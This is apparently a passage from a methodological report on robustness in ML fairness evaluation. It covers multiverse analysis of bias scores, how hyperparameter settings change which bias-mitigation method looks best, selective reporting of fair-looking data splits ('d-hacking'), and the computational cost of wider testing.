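The differences in completion were not statistically significant. The 12-point difference between the first two rows has a standard error of about 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Errors caused by the repository, such as missing files and broken software dependencies, fell significantly only with the ready-made environment.

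The comparison is confounded because the repositories with original documentation were different implementations of the same methods. Completing the task meant getting the code to run, and nobody checked the output against published claims. Still, the comparison gives teams a reason to publish a working environment along with their list of software versions. Adding a small example with its expected output may also help, because the last column shows that people who ran the code without errors often could not tell whether the result was right.

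### Running every reasonable combination

Even a perfect record describes only one set of choices. In a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, researchers run every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) applied this method to bias scores in *One Model Many Scores*. They used US census data to predict which low-income people under 65 had public health insurance, and measured the equalized odds difference by race.

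They varied nine design choices: which of race and sex to hide from the model (4 options), which racial groups to drop from the training data (5), whether to rescale numbers (2), how to divide age (4) and income (4) into bands, how to encode categories (2), the type of model (4), how to balance the split between training and test data (4), and the cutoff for a final decision (3).

4 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 61,440 combinations

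The equalized odds difference ranged from 0 to 1, the widest range possible, and correlated only weakly with performance (0.15 with F1). How the split was balanced explained 37.5% of the variation, its interaction with the cutoff another 31.3%, and the cutoff alone 8.1%. Every other choice or interaction explained less than 1%.

The researchers then kept each model's predictions fixed and changed only the evaluation. They compared all racial groups separately or merged the minorities into one group, kept or removed the groups missing from the training data, and tested on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles. The combinations of these choices gave each model 28 scores, and for 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9. One model with typical variation scored 0.64 when the groups were separate and 0.02 when the minorities were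 merged.

Very small groups probably explain much of this range, since the smallest racial group made up only 0.01% of the data. The split may have mattered so much because it determines which of those few people are in the test set. Repeating the analysis with five seeds gave similar importance figures, but that could happen even if a different kind of split came out fairest each time. Results should vary much less for a classifier tested on several hundred comments per group.

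The range also depends on which options count as reasonable. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage dropping groups from the test data but included that option because researchers do it. A team can widen the range by adding options that nobody should use, or narrow it by leaving out awkward ones. It should therefore write down its options, with a reason for each, before it sees any results.

For the toxicity classifier, a small multiverse takes almost no extra computation if the team saved its predictions, including those for the doubtful comments. Combining two rules for group membership, two for doubtful labels and three thresholds gives 12 gaps per run without any new training. Choices that affect training take much more computation. Three such choices with two options each would turn 40 runs into 320.

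Sampling the combinations can reduce that computation. When Simson and colleagues analysed a random 1% of their combinations, the importance figures had a correlation of 0.996 with those from the full set. The order of the minor choices was much less reliable, with a rank correlation of 0.53. But the sample still contained 614 of the 61,440 models, so a team with only eight combinations cannot expect one to be enough.

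### When one setup favours one method

Benchmarks usually test every mitigation method with the same settings, which may suit some methods better than others. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2024) used the code of a benchmark in which a method called HSIC had offered the best balance of accuracy and fairness. HSIC penalises a model when its predictions depend statistically on group membership. They tested seven methods on seven tabular datasets, each with seven combinations of mini-batch size, learning rate and network size.

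On the Adult census data, HSIC did best with the benchmark's own settings, but two other methods, PRemover and DiffDP, did as well or better with other settings. With mini-batches of 4,096 and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had succeeded earlier failed to learn the task at all, while AdvDebias and LAFTR, which had looked unimpressive, gave good fairness scores.

Mini-batch size may help explain HSIC's results, because the method estimates dependence by comparing pairs of people within a mini-batch. A mini-batch of 1,024 contains 523,776 pairs, and one of 32 contains 496. HSIC was less impressive on COMPAS and German Credit, where the default size was 32, but those datasets are also much smaller than the others, so batch size may not be the cause. Preprocessing may likewise explain why LAFTR did unusually well on COMPAS, where the benchmark's encoding of categories produced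 fewer columns.

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that most methods are competitive once each has suitable settings, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence against a single ranking. They compared the tuned methods using each method's best runs across settings and seeds, which favours methods with erratic results, and they relied on plots without significance tests. Their experiments give good reason to doubt that HSIC is best in general, but do not show that the methods are equally good.

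### Searching for a fair-looking result

If every method needs its own settings, a team has to search for them, and the search can turn up a setup that looks fair by luck. Black, Gillis and Hall demonstrated this in *D-Hacking* (2024) with mortgage data from Boston. They trained four types of model to reduce the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions, and repeated this with ten random splits into training and test data.

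| Model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on one selected split |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Logistic regression had about twice the average gap of the other models, yet it looked the fairest on the selected split. A company could publish only that split, and all its numbers would be real. On German Credit, the gap for logistic regression averaged 9.2% but was 0.8% on one split. The paper again calls it the least fair model on average, but the four models' averages were all between 8.1% and 9.2%, too close to rank with confidence.

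Searching for a fairer model can be legitimate, and US discrimination law can even require it, because a company may have to show that no less discriminatory alternative would meet its needs. But as with choosing among seeds, the team has to test the chosen model on new data, and a fresh test set from the same source may not be enough if the model will be used elsewhere. In a second experiment, Black and colleagues tested models on people from a different area or population. The gap grew in all eight cases, and for logistic regression on the mortgage data it rose from 8.7% to 30.6%.

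A multiverse analysis carries the same risk, since someone could run all 28 evaluations and publish only the most flattering one. Simson and colleagues warn against this and recommend publishing every result. Black and colleagues add that developers should document all their analyses and register their fairness tests in advance, by filing a dated plan before they see the results. The sample record covers this in its rows for settings tried, selection of runs and the main score, but readers have to trust those rows unless the team filed its plan publicly.

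### What wider testing costs

Ganesh and colleagues' experiments used seven methods, each with seven settings and three strengths, which makes 147 models per dataset for a single seed. On Adult, where a model trains in under two minutes at the default settings, training all 147 takes about four and a half hours. If each model took 1.3 hours, like the dialogue model that Eaton and Naghavi retrained, one seed would take eight days and 20 seeds would take more than five months on one processor.

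Few teams can do all of that, but much of the benefit comes from the steps that take the least work. Recomputing the score from saved predictions under every reasonable evaluation rule takes minutes, so there is little reason to leave it out. In the census study, changing the rule alone could move the same model from one end of the scale to the other. Tuning the baseline as much as the other method also adds little work. With four learning rates for each method, the sample record needs only eight runs beyond the 40.

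For choices that require retraining, the team can extend the randomised pairs described earlier to cleaning rules and settings, using a new combination for each pair. Twenty pairs would then cover up to 20 combinations without extra training runs. Results would probably vary more from pair to pair, so a small benefit would be harder to detect, and the team would learn little about which choice mattered. But the average would show how the method performs across reasonable setups, which is what readers usually want to know.

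A team that can train only once can still vary the evaluation. But it should claim only that "with these cleaning rules and settings, the gap fell by 2 points", not that "the method reduces bias".
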